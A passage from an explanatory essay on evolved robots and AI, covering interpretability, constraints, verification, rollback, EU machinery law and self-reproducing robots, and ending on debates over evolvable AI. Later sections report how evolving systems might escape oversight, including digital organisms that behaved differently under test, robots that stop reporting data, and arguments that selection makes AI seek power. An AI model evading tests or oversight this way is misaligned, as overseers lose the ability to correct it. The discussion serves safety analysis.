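The researchers measured modularity with a standard quantity called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If 90% of connections are inside modules and chance would give 50%, Q is 0.4.

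| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

On this task, the networks with a connection cost had a clearer, more modular structure and also performed better. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* also describes earlier experiments in which networks became modular because the goal kept switching between tasks that shared subproblems. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that connection costs can also produce modules within modules.

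Clune and colleagues plausibly say that modular networks are easier to understand, but they did not ask anyone to explain one. They did check whether the modules had separate functions. In 39% of the runs that penalized connections, one node gave perfect answers for the left side and another for the right, which never happened without the penalty. However, the penalty also increased modularity on a task that can't be divided, so a cluster of connections in a diagram doesn't always have its own function.

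### Small controllers as dynamical systems

Discover's *Evolving A Conscious Machine* reports the more pessimistic view of Inman Harvey, of the Sussex group, that people can't analyse how evolved robots work. Randall Beer's research is a good counterexample. Beer evolved small neural networks as controllers and treated each network, its body and its surroundings as one dynamical system, a set of equations for how every quantity changes over time. In one well-known case, a simulated agent had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It moved back and forth beneath an object before staying or leaving, and Beer traced how this movement and the network's internal state together determined which it did.

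A single neuron shows how such an analysis works. In the kind of network Beer used, its state y changes according to

τ × dy/dt = −y + w × σ(y + θ) + I

τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, w is the strength of its connection to itself, θ is a threshold and I is the input. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The analyst finds where the neuron settles by setting the rate of change to zero and solving for y.

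With w = 8, θ = −4 and no input, the neuron has three resting points, at about 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The middle one is unstable, so the neuron moves towards 0.17 if it starts below 4 and towards 7.83 if it starts above. A lasting input above about 1.07 removes the lower resting point. The neuron then moves to the higher one and stays near it after the input ends, so it works as a one-bit memory. The equation also predicts the neuron's response to untested inputs.

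Beer's results show that people can understand small evolved controllers in detail, but the work becomes much harder as networks grow, because each extra neuron adds an equation. The robot's body and surroundings add more equations.

### Taking a design apart

Holding parts constant or removing them, as Thompson did, works on any design that people can test repeatedly, but it can mislead. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so both look useless. Thompson also found cells whose individual influence was too slight for his tests to detect, although holding all of them constant caused a noticeable loss of performance. He had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time when testing these cells.

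Researchers can study an evolved machine by examining its ancestors, which conventional engineering rarely allows. The computer can store every genotype, and for Thompson's whole experiment this would take only about 56 megabytes. When a new ability appears, researchers can compare the child with its parents to see what changed. The early version of a mechanism may also be easier to recognise than the refined one. But knowing which mutation mattered doesn't necessarily explain why it did, as Thompson and Layzell found when two different circuits had the same logic diagram.

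Changing the environment reveals what a design depends on, even if nobody knows how the design works, but somebody has to think of the right change. Heating a chip is an obvious test, but few people would think to unplug a soldering iron on another bench.

### Searching for readable programs

Another approach is to evolve the controller as a program that people can read. *BASIL* (2025) evolves compact sets of rules, and earlier researchers evolved decision trees and algebraic formulas. Genetic programming has already produced small, interpretable controllers for continuous movement, according to *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), which searches for programs to control characters in 14 games. AlphaEvolve, which searches with a language model, produced a readable scheduling formula that fits on one line.

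*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied such a search to LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. The language model GPT-4o wrote and revised short Python programs. Each program took in eight readings, such as height, speed and tilt, and fired one of three engines or none. The researchers compared the programs with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

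The best program had 59 lines, while the neural network had about 10,000 parameters. The program succeeded in 70% of its trials and the network in 60%. The only number of trials the paper gives is ten, and if these figures come from ten trials each, the difference is one landing.

Success meant a score of at least 200, and the program averaged 144, compared with 214 for the network. If 70% of the program's trials scored 200 or more, the rest averaged at most about 12. Many of the network's failures may have been near misses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their programs tend either to succeed clearly or to fail completely, which makes it hard to accept their claim that the programs are more reliable.

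Being able to read the program is still useful. In the simplified version that Guo and colleagues published, a lander close to the ground and falling too fast always fires its main engine, whatever its tilt. A reader can see that this would push a tilted lander sideways. The full program has some extra checks, and an engineer could add another without retraining anything. But to find out how often the lander will be tilted at that point, somebody has to run the simulation or work through the physics.

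Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also gave the language model visual feedback on the controllers' behaviour so that it could identify patterns of failure. They report that the programs performed about as well as neural networks trained with PPO on two standard tasks, so readable programs can compete with networks on some simple problems. But a longer program may be no easier to understand than a network, particularly since evolved programs can accumulate instructions that do nothing.

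### Does safety need an explanation or a prediction?

To use a machine safely, people need to predict when it will fail. They can do this for familiar conditions by testing it, even if they don't know how it works. Thompson's temperature measurements support predictions of this kind. An explanation can't replace such tests, because someone could understand every line of the lunar lander's program and still not know how often the lander crashes.

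Explanations matter more when conditions change. The circuits that picked up radio signals could have passed the same test every day as long as nearby computers were on. Only someone who knew about the signals would have a reason to repeat the test with the computers off. Knowing the mechanism also helps people repair a design without causing a new fault.

Even a partial explanation of an evolved machine can be useful. Thompson and Layzell worried that an evolved circuit might work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which a test of a few seconds wouldn't reveal. Their analysis showed that the tone circuit returns to the same stable logic state every time the input goes high, so an error is very unlikely to build up over many cycles. They reached this conclusion without knowing how the silicon stored the length of a pulse, but they would have needed to know that to predict how well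 the circuit would work on another chip.

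## Can an evolved design be kept within limits, and withdrawn if it fails?

People can limit what an evolved robot does even if they can't fully explain how it works. The easiest way to start is by restricting the parts the search can use. A search that can choose only 5-watt motors will never fit a 500-watt one. But a robot with 50 of these motors could still draw 250 watts, so the designer also needs rules about combinations of parts.

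### Grammars for feasible bodies

*PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Choudhury, 2026) uses a grammar of such rules to build simulated robots with two to eight legs around a central torso. The grammar spaces the legs evenly, 90 degrees apart on a four-legged robot. Mutation can shift each leg by at most 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), so no sequence of rules can put all four legs on the same side.

The researchers counted a body as valid if the simulator could load it and run it without numerical errors. Every body the grammar produced passed. When they edited bodies in ways that ignored the structure, between 0% and 82% passed, depending on the kind of edit.

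A valid body may still be useless. Debnath and Choudhury added requirements for stability, mass, the area between the feet and leg spacing in a harder test with eight-legged robots. About 13% of new bodies from the grammar met the loosest version of the requirements, and 1% met the strictest. When the researchers drew all 64 leg measurements independently, none of 6,000 bodies met even the loosest version.

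The coordinated placement of the legs matters more here than the grammar. In a separate test, a hand-written program that spaced the legs the same way did about as well, so designers can get the benefit without a formal grammar.

Rules that keep out bad designs can also keep out good ones. When the researchers edited the robot's description file freely, about 41% of the results were invalid, but the best fitness was 0.77, compared with 0.35 for the grammar. With only eight runs, this difference could be due to chance. The rules also don't guarantee that a body can walk. Of 400 mutated bodies from the grammar, 30 moved less than 2 cm.

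### When the reward outweighs the penalty

Building rules can't guarantee limits on behaviour, such as "never fall over". The search can enforce such a limit with a *penalty*, which subtracts points from any design that breaks it, or a *hard constraint*, which removes the design whatever its score.

The imaginary walker shows how a penalty can fail. At 1.5 steps per second and a reach of 0.4, the best upright walker covers 200 cm. A walker that topples after two seconds covers 1.2 times its leg length. Suppose a fall takes 50 cm off the walker's score.

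| Leg length (cm) | Distance (cm) | Score with penalty | Score with hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 240 (fell) | 190 | removed |
| 300 | 360 (fell) | 310 | removed |

The penalty is large enough to stop two-metre legs from winning, but not three-metre legs. If it were raised to 1,000 cm, legs longer than ten metres could still win. A cap of 160 cm on leg length would solve the problem without any penalty, because a walker that falls could then cover at most 192 cm.

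Hard constraints have a different weakness. If every walker in the first generation falls, the constraint removes them all and the search has nothing to build on. In 2000 Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a widely used compromise. A design that meets the constraints always beats one that doesn't, and two designs that both meet them compete on score. If neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins. A walker slightly over its toppling limit would therefore beat one far over it, even though both fall. This lets the search progress towards upright walkers, and a walker that falls can't beat an upright one by travelling farther.

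Scoring designs by how far they are from meeting the requirements doesn't always lead a search to a feasible one. Debnath and Choudhury gave a standard optimiser such a score for eight-legged bodies. It found no feasible body within 200 tests in any of 20 runs when it set each leg's measurements separately, but it succeeded in all 20 when it searched through the grammar. The encoding made the difference in these short searches, though a larger budget might have changed the first result.

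Any constraint also depends on the model that checks it. Wilhelm and colleagues, who used a solver to choose parts from catalogues, give this example of a constraint for a wheeled robot:

target speed ≤ motor revolutions per second × wheel diameter × π

A motor that turns a 4 cm wheel five times a second gives a speed of 62.8 cm per second, which satisfies a target of 60. If friction slows the motor by 10%, the real robot reaches only 56.5. The solver's design misses the target because the constraint it was given left out friction. Wilhelm and colleagues note that engineers may have to measure such losses, because neither a language model nor a catalogue can supply them reliably.

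### Tests that the search never saw

A design can meet every constraint during the search and still depend on the conditions it was tested in. Engineers can check for this with *held-out tests*, which use floors, loads or lighting not used in selection. If the search varied its conditions at random (domain randomisation), some of these tests should go beyond the range it covered.

A perfect test record, like a search that finds no exploits, only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 independent trials without a failure, that limit is about 1%, so a robot that repeats the task 1,000 times a day could still fail several times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

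Held-out tests also lose their value if people use them to choose between designs. Suppose 20 designs each fail 10% of the time, and each gets 20 trials. One design has a 12% chance of passing them all:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The chance that at least one of the 20 designs has a perfect record is about 93%. If the engineers release that design and quote its record, they will greatly overstate its reliability. They need a further set of trials, which they run only once, on the design they have already chosen.

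### Searching for failures

Random trials are poor at finding rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a walking robot falls only when friction, slope, load, battery voltage and motor delay are each in the worst tenth of their range. A random trial has a one in 100,000 chance of producing that combination.

Engineers can run a second search for conditions that make the robot fall. Each genotype is a list of test conditions, and its fitness is higher the closer those conditions bring the robot to falling. If each bad condition makes the robot a little less stable, the search can find them one at a time, as an evolutionary algorithm can build up an exploit in steps. Aviation researchers have used a related method, adaptive stress testing, to find simulated near-collisions involving ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

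This works less well when a machine fails without warning, or fails because of a condition that isn't on the list, such as the presence of the soldering iron that some evolved oscillators needed.

A failure search can also exploit simulator errors and find falls that could never happen. This is less serious than the usual kind of exploit, because a false alarm leads to an extra test, whereas a missed failure could injure someone. Engineers can also feed genuine failures back into the design search, but the conditions that caused them then become part of selection, so engineers can no longer use them as held-out tests.

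### What can a proof cover?

Engineers can test a controller in individual cases, or use *formal verification* to try to prove that it stays within a limit for every input in a given range. A tiny neural network with two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, shows how this works and why it gets difficult. One hidden unit computes max(0, a − b), the other max(0, b − a), and the network adds the results to produce a motor command. An engineer wants to prove that the command never exceeds 1.5.

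A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that their sum can't exceed 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. But the two units can't both be active. If a is larger than b, the second unit gives 0, and if b is larger, the first one does. Checking these cases separately proves that the command never exceeds 1, so it stays within the limit.

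Each hidden unit can be on or off, so the number of cases to check can double with every unit added. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method that rules out most combinations without checking them one by one. They used it to prove properties of 300-unit networks developed for a drone version of ACAS X.

Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can verify some networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to one image can alter the network's answer. How large a network can be verified therefore depends on the question. Floreano and Mondada's Khepera controller is tiny next to such networks. Strgar and Kriegman's shared controller has 620,912 parameters, and proving that none of its millions of possible bodies ever tips over would be far harder than answering a narrow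 question about one input.

It is harder to prove something about a robot's movement than about a single command. Each command moves the body, which changes the next sensor readings, so the proof has to follow every possible path. If uncertainty about the robot's position grows by 10% at each step, at 20 steps a second, it is almost seven times as large after one second and about 190 million times after ten. Verifiers use tighter methods to slow this growth, but proofs covering long periods remain difficult. They also rely on a mathematical model of the body and the floor, so the reality gap affects proofs as well as simulated tests.

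### Limits outside the design

A separate device with its own sensors can enforce limits while the robot is running. It compares the robot's speed, force and position with fixed limits, and slows or stops the motors if the robot exceeds one. The evolved controller can't change those limits, and engineers can keep the device simple enough to check thoroughly. A kill switch is the simplest version, though it becomes more complicated if robots can reproduce.

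If selection can change the body, the same setting may allow very different forces. The force at the tip of a leg is

F = τ / L

where τ is the motor's torque and L is the length of the leg. With a limit of 10 newton-metres, a 25 cm leg can push with 40 newtons and a 10 cm leg with 100. Engineers have to recalculate the torque limit for each new body or measure the contact force directly.

To keep a robot inside an area, the device has to act before the robot reaches the edge. The distance it needs is

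d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the device's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 35 cm to stop. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.2 metres.

Stopping isn't always safe. If the device cuts the power to a tall legged robot, the robot may fall on someone. It might be safer for the robot to lower itself to the ground first, but that requires a working controller, and the controller may be the part that failed.

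Researchers also have to decide whether to simulate the device during the search. If they leave it out, the robot may stumble the first time the device slows its motors. If they include it, selection may favour robots that depend on it, for example by running at full speed towards the edge of their area until the device stops them. Engineers can detect this by counting how often the device acts.

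### Restoring an earlier version

If a design fails after release, its maker may want to go back to an earlier one. The computer already stores each design as a genotype and can record its parents, but recreating a robot also requires the encoding, the parts list, the controller's learned settings and the software that runs it. For example, if a later version of the encoding uses the third number in the genotype to set the length of the right leg instead of the left, the old genotype will produce a different robot.

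Lineage records can help trace a fault. Suppose a design has 1,000 ancestors in a single line, and the fault has persisted since it first appeared. The maker can test the middle ancestor to find out which half of the line contains the change, then repeat the test on that half. About ten tests will find the mutation, and the records will show which other designs inherited it. Crossover makes this harder because each design has two parents. Some faults are also harder to trace because they appear only when several individually harmless mutations combine.

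The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether an old design will behave as it did before. Thompson and Layzell could still study an early ancestor of the tone circuit, but Brodbeck's retested robots and Whitley's copied oscillator didn't always perform as they had originally. None of these machines had kept learning after release.

Withdrawing a design is harder when the robot learns in use. Its controller may have adapted to a motor that has lost 20% of its strength, and the robot loses that adaptation if the maker restores the original controller. Even if the original passed all its tests, it was tested with new motors, so the maker would need to test it again with worn ones.

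What a robot learns is easier to undo if it is stored separately from the released design. With Cully's six-legged robot, for example, deleting the learned corrections would restore the original map of gaits, and the robot could then adapt again. A controller that overwrites its own settings as it learns can be restored only if somebody has saved a copy of the originals.

Restoring a robot's earlier software doesn't undo changes to its body. If the maker has already fitted longer legs, the old controller may be too weak to move them, as in Cheney and colleagues' thought experiment about mutated bodies. Robots without a network connection will also keep the faulty version until somebody visits them. In a fleet of 1,000 with 5% offline, that would be 50 robots.

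Other systems may also depend on the faulty design. A warehouse that has timed its conveyor belts to suit a fast robot will have to slow them down for the slower robot it replaced. Other searches may have used the design as a parent, and a skill library like Auto-Robotist's may contain advice that came from it. The maker has to find and correct any designs descended from it and any such advice separately.

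### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. It exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers most of the evolved robots described so far. A company selling an evolved robot for ordinary industrial use would have to comply.

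The Regulation has no special category for evolved designs. Its rules for "self-evolving behaviour" concern how a machine behaves, not how it was designed. An evolved leg would normally fall under the ordinary rules, while a hand-designed robot with a safety system that keeps learning would face stricter ones.

#### Who checks the machine?

Two of the six categories in the strictest part of the Regulation's list concern machine learning. They are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. An example could be a learning camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes close. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess products in all six categories. For machinery with a built-in system, only that system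 needs this assessment. The manufacturer can choose between three assessment procedures.

| Procedure | What the independent body checks |
|---|---|
| EU type-examination | The design; the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it |
| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products |
| Unit verification | Each individual product |

Type-examination suits a search that produces one design for mass production. A company that evolves a different safety system for every customer would probably find full quality assurance more practical. If a robot's walking controller learns but has no safety function, the robot doesn't belong in either machine-learning category. Unless another category on the list applies, the manufacturer can assess the robot without an independent body.

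Article 3 of the Regulation defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving", so it is not entirely clear whether the term covers neural networks that stop learning before they go on sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that most machine-learning systems stay fixed once in use, but argues that the Regulation applies based on a system's capabilities, not only on when it learns. On this reading, a fixed network might still need an independent assessment. Intertek's interpretation is not official guidance, and the company would gain business from a broad one.

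#### Rules for machines that change

The European Union sets several requirements that matter for a machine that learns in use. The manufacturer must:

- assess hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution, before putting it on the market
- keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space"
- prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning
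- make it possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe
- enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by its software, and the storage of that data for a year.

The machine must also be able to log each version of its safety software installed after its release, and to keep each record for five years after the installation. This would help establish which version a robot was running when it failed. But the rule doesn't require a working copy of each version, so a manufacturer could comply and still be unable to restore an old one.

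Legal responsibility for a change made after sale depends largely on whether the manufacturer planned it. A *substantial modification* is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain extra protective measures. Suppose a customer runs a new search and fits a robot with longer legs that make it likely to tip over. If the robot then needs extra protection to keep it stable, the change would be a substantial modification, and the customer would take on the manufacturer's legal duties. If the manufacturer planned from the start for the robot to learn after sale, that learning is not a substantial modification, so the original risk assessment has to cover it.

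The Regulation also distinguishes between *withdrawal*, which stops products in the supply chain from reaching users, and *recall*, which gets them back from users. Sending out an earlier version of the software, which is neither, may be enough to correct a faulty controller, but a dangerous robot body would usually require a recall or a repair.

#### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems across many industries, would have overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU amended both laws so that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including its rules on human oversight, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The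 additions must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation may apply without them for up to about 18 months.

The amendments are meant to keep manufacturers from needing two separate assessments of the same machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational risk organisation, cautions that the amendments' effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

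### What do robot safety standards assume?

Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to turn general legal requirements into specific tests. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. The revision incorporated guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on how hard a robot may press against or strike different parts of a person's body.

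Under this approach, engineers assess one specific robot doing a specific job in a specific place, and reassess it when somebody makes a relevant change. This works well when people make the changes knowingly, but if a controller adjusts itself slightly every day, there is no obvious point at which to reassess it.

Small changes can add up. Suppose a robot strikes with at most 100 newtons when engineers assess it, the limit for its job is 140, and learning raises the force by 0.5% a day. No single day's change looks important, but the robot exceeds the limit on day 68. An independent force limit would prevent this, and so would a rule that each new version of the controller must pass the full set of tests before the robot uses it. The rule would also stop the robot from adapting immediately to a worn motor or a new floor.

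In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that harmonised standards dealing with AI were not yet available under the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply. Until such standards exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards, where available, for the requirements on high-risk AI.

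## What changes if robots reproduce and evolve without people?

In every search described so far, people own the computer or the robot arm that makes the next generation, and evolution stops when they switch it off. If robots could make their own offspring, a faulty design might spread faster than anyone could withdraw it. Selection would also favour robots that were good at reproducing, even if they did their jobs badly.

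Evolution of this kind needs copying, inheritance, variation and selection. Copying means new robots appear, and inheritance means they resemble their parents more than they resemble other robots. Variation means robots differ, and selection means some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring a robot leaves. Robots that a factory makes as identical copies don't evolve, because there is no variation among them.

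### How close are robots to reproducing?

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself. It was a tower of four 10 cm cubes with electromagnets on their faces, each split into two halves that could swivel against each other. The tower bent over, picked up spare cubes from fixed supply points and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Every spare cube already contained its motor, electronics and program. As Eiben and colleagues point out, the robots could not evolve because they had no genotype and the copies were identical.

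In 2021 the xenobot researchers reported that a second kind of frog-cell cluster, which swims with cilia, can reproduce. The clusters push loose cells in a dish into piles, and a pile of about 50 or more cells develops into a new swimmer within about five days. Lines started by round parents lasted one or two generations. An evolutionary algorithm produced a C-shaped design, and lines started by parents that the researchers cut into that shape by hand lasted up to four generations. But each offspring grows from whatever pile its parents happened to make, so it doesn't inherit the C shape.

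A robot from Columbia University (2025) grows but does not reproduce. It is made of bars that can lengthen or shorten and have magnets at their ends. A pyramid of these bars picked up an extra bar, used it as a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster.

*Embodied evolution* comes closer to full evolution, but only the software evolves, and the number of robots stays the same. Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack introduced it around 2000, using the light-seeking robots that evolved to spin towards their target. Each robot carried its own controller and sent pieces of it to nearby robots. More successful robots sent pieces more often and were less likely to accept them from others. Good controllers therefore spread without a central computer to compare scores, and the exchange could continue after people had put the robots to work.

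Eiben and colleagues also list the Robot Baby Project of 2016, in which two robots' genotypes supplied the design for a third, which people assembled.

| Machine | Copying | Inheritance | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes (2005) | Yes, from ready-made cubes | No | No | No |
| Robot Baby (2016) | One child, built by people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swimming xenobots (2021) | Yes, for a few generations | Not of the parent's shape | By chance | Only beforehand, in simulation |
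| Columbia's growing robot (2025) | No | No | Only as one robot grows | No |
| Embodied evolution | Controllers only | Controllers only | Controllers only | Controllers only |

#### The forecast for 2031

In 2021 Eiben and colleagues predicted that the first "(semi-)autonomously reproducing and evolving robots" would probably arrive within a decade. Half of that time has passed, and whether the forecast is on course depends on what counts as semi-autonomous. Their paper shows Brodbeck's robot arm in Cambridge as an example of a semi-automated reproduction facility, and that arm had built ten generations of robots by 2015. If that counts, the predicted robots already existed in 2021.

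As of October 2026, nobody appears to have come close to making robots that reproduce and evolve without people. Even the Autonomous Robot Evolution fabricator depends on people for motors, batteries and processors. These parts come from factories with long supply chains, so a robot population can grow only as fast as people deliver them. Until printers can make such parts, this dependence limits robot reproduction more reliably than any safety rule.

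One practical reason to remove people from the process is that evolving robots could adapt to their work in places engineers can't easily reach to redesign them, such as deep mines, nuclear power plants, the sea floor and other planets. But they would also be hard to supervise there.

### Second-order engineering

In what Eiben and colleagues call *second-order engineering*, people design a process that designs robots, so they have to build safety into the process. Evolution produces many failures for each success. It also often puts an existing part to an unexpected new use, so a safety assessment of today's robots may not apply to their descendants.

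Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots could do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal, because they have bodies and could act in large numbers, as ants and wasps do. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligent machines, whose risk many people dismiss because they doubt that such machines will exist. Eiben and colleagues describe three risks.

*Multiplication* means that the robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. Suppose ten robots each build one copy a week, and so do all their descendants. After 20 weeks there would be about ten million robots. A facility that builds five a day would produce only 700 in that time.

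*Maladaptation* means that robots become good at their task in ways that harm people. It is the same problem as an exploit in a simulator, but with real damage. Robots that need building material might take stones from houses, and robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres.

*Domination* means people gradually leave decisions to robots that are cleverer, stronger or steadier than they are. The robots might treat people well, as parents treat a child, but people would lose some of their freedom.

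Of these risks, maladaptation is the best supported, because searches already produce designs that score well in unwanted ways, even when robots don't reproduce by themselves. Multiplication follows from simple arithmetic, but only if the robots can get parts. Domination would require robots far more capable than any evolved so far.

### Can a kill switch stop evolution?

The main safeguard that Eiben and colleagues propose is central reproduction. Robots in the field could qualify as parents, but only a reproduction centre could build their offspring. Its staff could limit the number of robots made each day, test each one before release, and inspect a genotype before building a robot from it. The centre would also have a kill switch to halt evolution by shutting down production.

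This switch stops the production of new robots, but not those already released. Suppose the centre has released 700 robots when its staff find out that some of them cut up tyres. After the centre closes, somebody still has to stop or collect the 700. If the robots exchange controllers, as in embodied evolution, their behaviour can also continue to evolve after the closure, so the people in charge would need a way to block those exchanges.

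Eiben and colleagues suggest two further controls. One is to use simulations to predict where evolution is heading, so that people can intervene early. They admit that nobody can yet model the evolution of robots in the real world, but weather forecasts and models of epidemics, they note, are useful without being exact. The other is *value loading*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea, in which the robots would start with built-in values that make them safe, such as having no drive to reproduce outside the centre.

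Each control could fail as the robots change:

- Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues consider this very unlikely. As a precaution, people could make the robots depend on an ingredient and control its supply.
- Robots might stop sending data about what they do, which Eiben and colleagues consider more realistic. A compulsory recorder, like the one in an aircraft, would partly solve this.
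- Mutations might remove the built-in values, so the centre would have to check every new robot for them.
- People might grow fond of the robots and be reluctant to switch them off.

People's fondness for certain robots could affect selection even if no robot intended to charm them. Suppose that people switch off 10% of plain robots each month but only 5% of those with big eyes and pleasant sounds. After two years, about 8% of the plain robots would still be running, compared with 29% of the appealing ones. If robots that run longer have more offspring, appealing features will spread.

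Checking every new robot is difficult, because a test that misses a fault once may miss it in every generation. Ofria's digital organisms got past a check on every mutant by copying themselves more slowly in the test environment than outside it. The centre would therefore need to keep changing its tests and compare their results with how the robots behave after release.

### Who is responsible for a robot nobody designed?

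A *responsibility gap* occurs when something may cause serious harm but it is unclear whom to hold responsible. People are normally responsible for things they can control to some degree. In second-order engineering, people write the encoding and the rules for mutation and crossover, but they may be unable to foresee a design that appears many generations later. Eiben and colleagues leave open how far the original designers are responsible for such a design.

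To narrow the gap, Eiben and colleagues use a theory of control by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The system must respond to human interests (*tracking*), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and why it matters morally (*tracing*). Eiben and colleagues add that people should be able to monitor the process as it happens. They think central reproduction and prediction would largely satisfy the tracking condition. But nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

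Somebody also has to be responsible for taking precautions before anything goes wrong. A written rule could assign that duty even if nobody could predict the next design, for example by making the operator of a reproduction centre liable for every robot it releases. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to assess the changes they plan for machines that learn. It is less clear who would count as the manufacturer if one robot built another on the sea floor.

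Eiben and colleagues also consider whether people might have obligations to the robots. Reproduction is one of the main differences between living and non-living things, so some people may come to see evolving robots as alive and using the kill switch as killing them. If enough people held this view, it could delay the use of the switch in an emergency. The paper does not show that such robots could suffer or have interests.

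### From robots to evolvable AI

Software doesn't need motors or batteries to reproduce, so it could begin to evolve without people sooner than robots could. The dispute over whether this is about to happen goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

Hendrycks started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three. He added that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where individuals return favours, and he doubted that these would exist between people and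 much more capable machines. He therefore expected advanced AI to become selfish and seek power.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or did not breed from them. In their view, what matters is who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control.

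Boudry and Friederich also point out that engineers, unlike natural evolution, can foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and replace a whole design at once. A selfish tendency would therefore have less chance to build up over many generations. But they think domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army that selects AI systems for lethality has domesticated them, just as some breeders selected dogs for fighting.

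Competition between companies could still produce a result that none of them wants. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, use an economic model to study firms whose AI helps to produce and promote more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines could displace those that serve the firm efficiently. For example, if a purchasing program recommended slightly more AI than the firm needs, the people approving each purchase might still help the program to spread. Ely and Szentes find that the AI's transparency is a crucial factor. Their model shows one way selection could go wrong under human control, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

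#### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a broader warning by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from open competition and human control weakens.

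Much of the evidence offered for the ecosystem scenario comes from experiments with digital organisms. In Tierra, which Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Nobody gave them a fitness function, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions, then hosts that resisted them, then programs that exploited the parasites. This is good evidence that cheating can evolve without intelligence or intent. But Ray built Tierra for self-copying programs, and today's AI models don't run in that kind of environment.

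AI could also evolve faster than animals. An AI system could write an improvement directly into its copies, whereas an animal's genes do not pass on what it has learned. The system could also search public code for a function it lacks, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI might become a "major transition", a rare change in how living things store information or form larger units, such as the origin of many-celled organisms. An article from The Conversation, republished by Open Forum as *The evolution of AI* (2026), praises their biological analysis but calls this claim premature. AI systems are becoming more complex and working in teams, but similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

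### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

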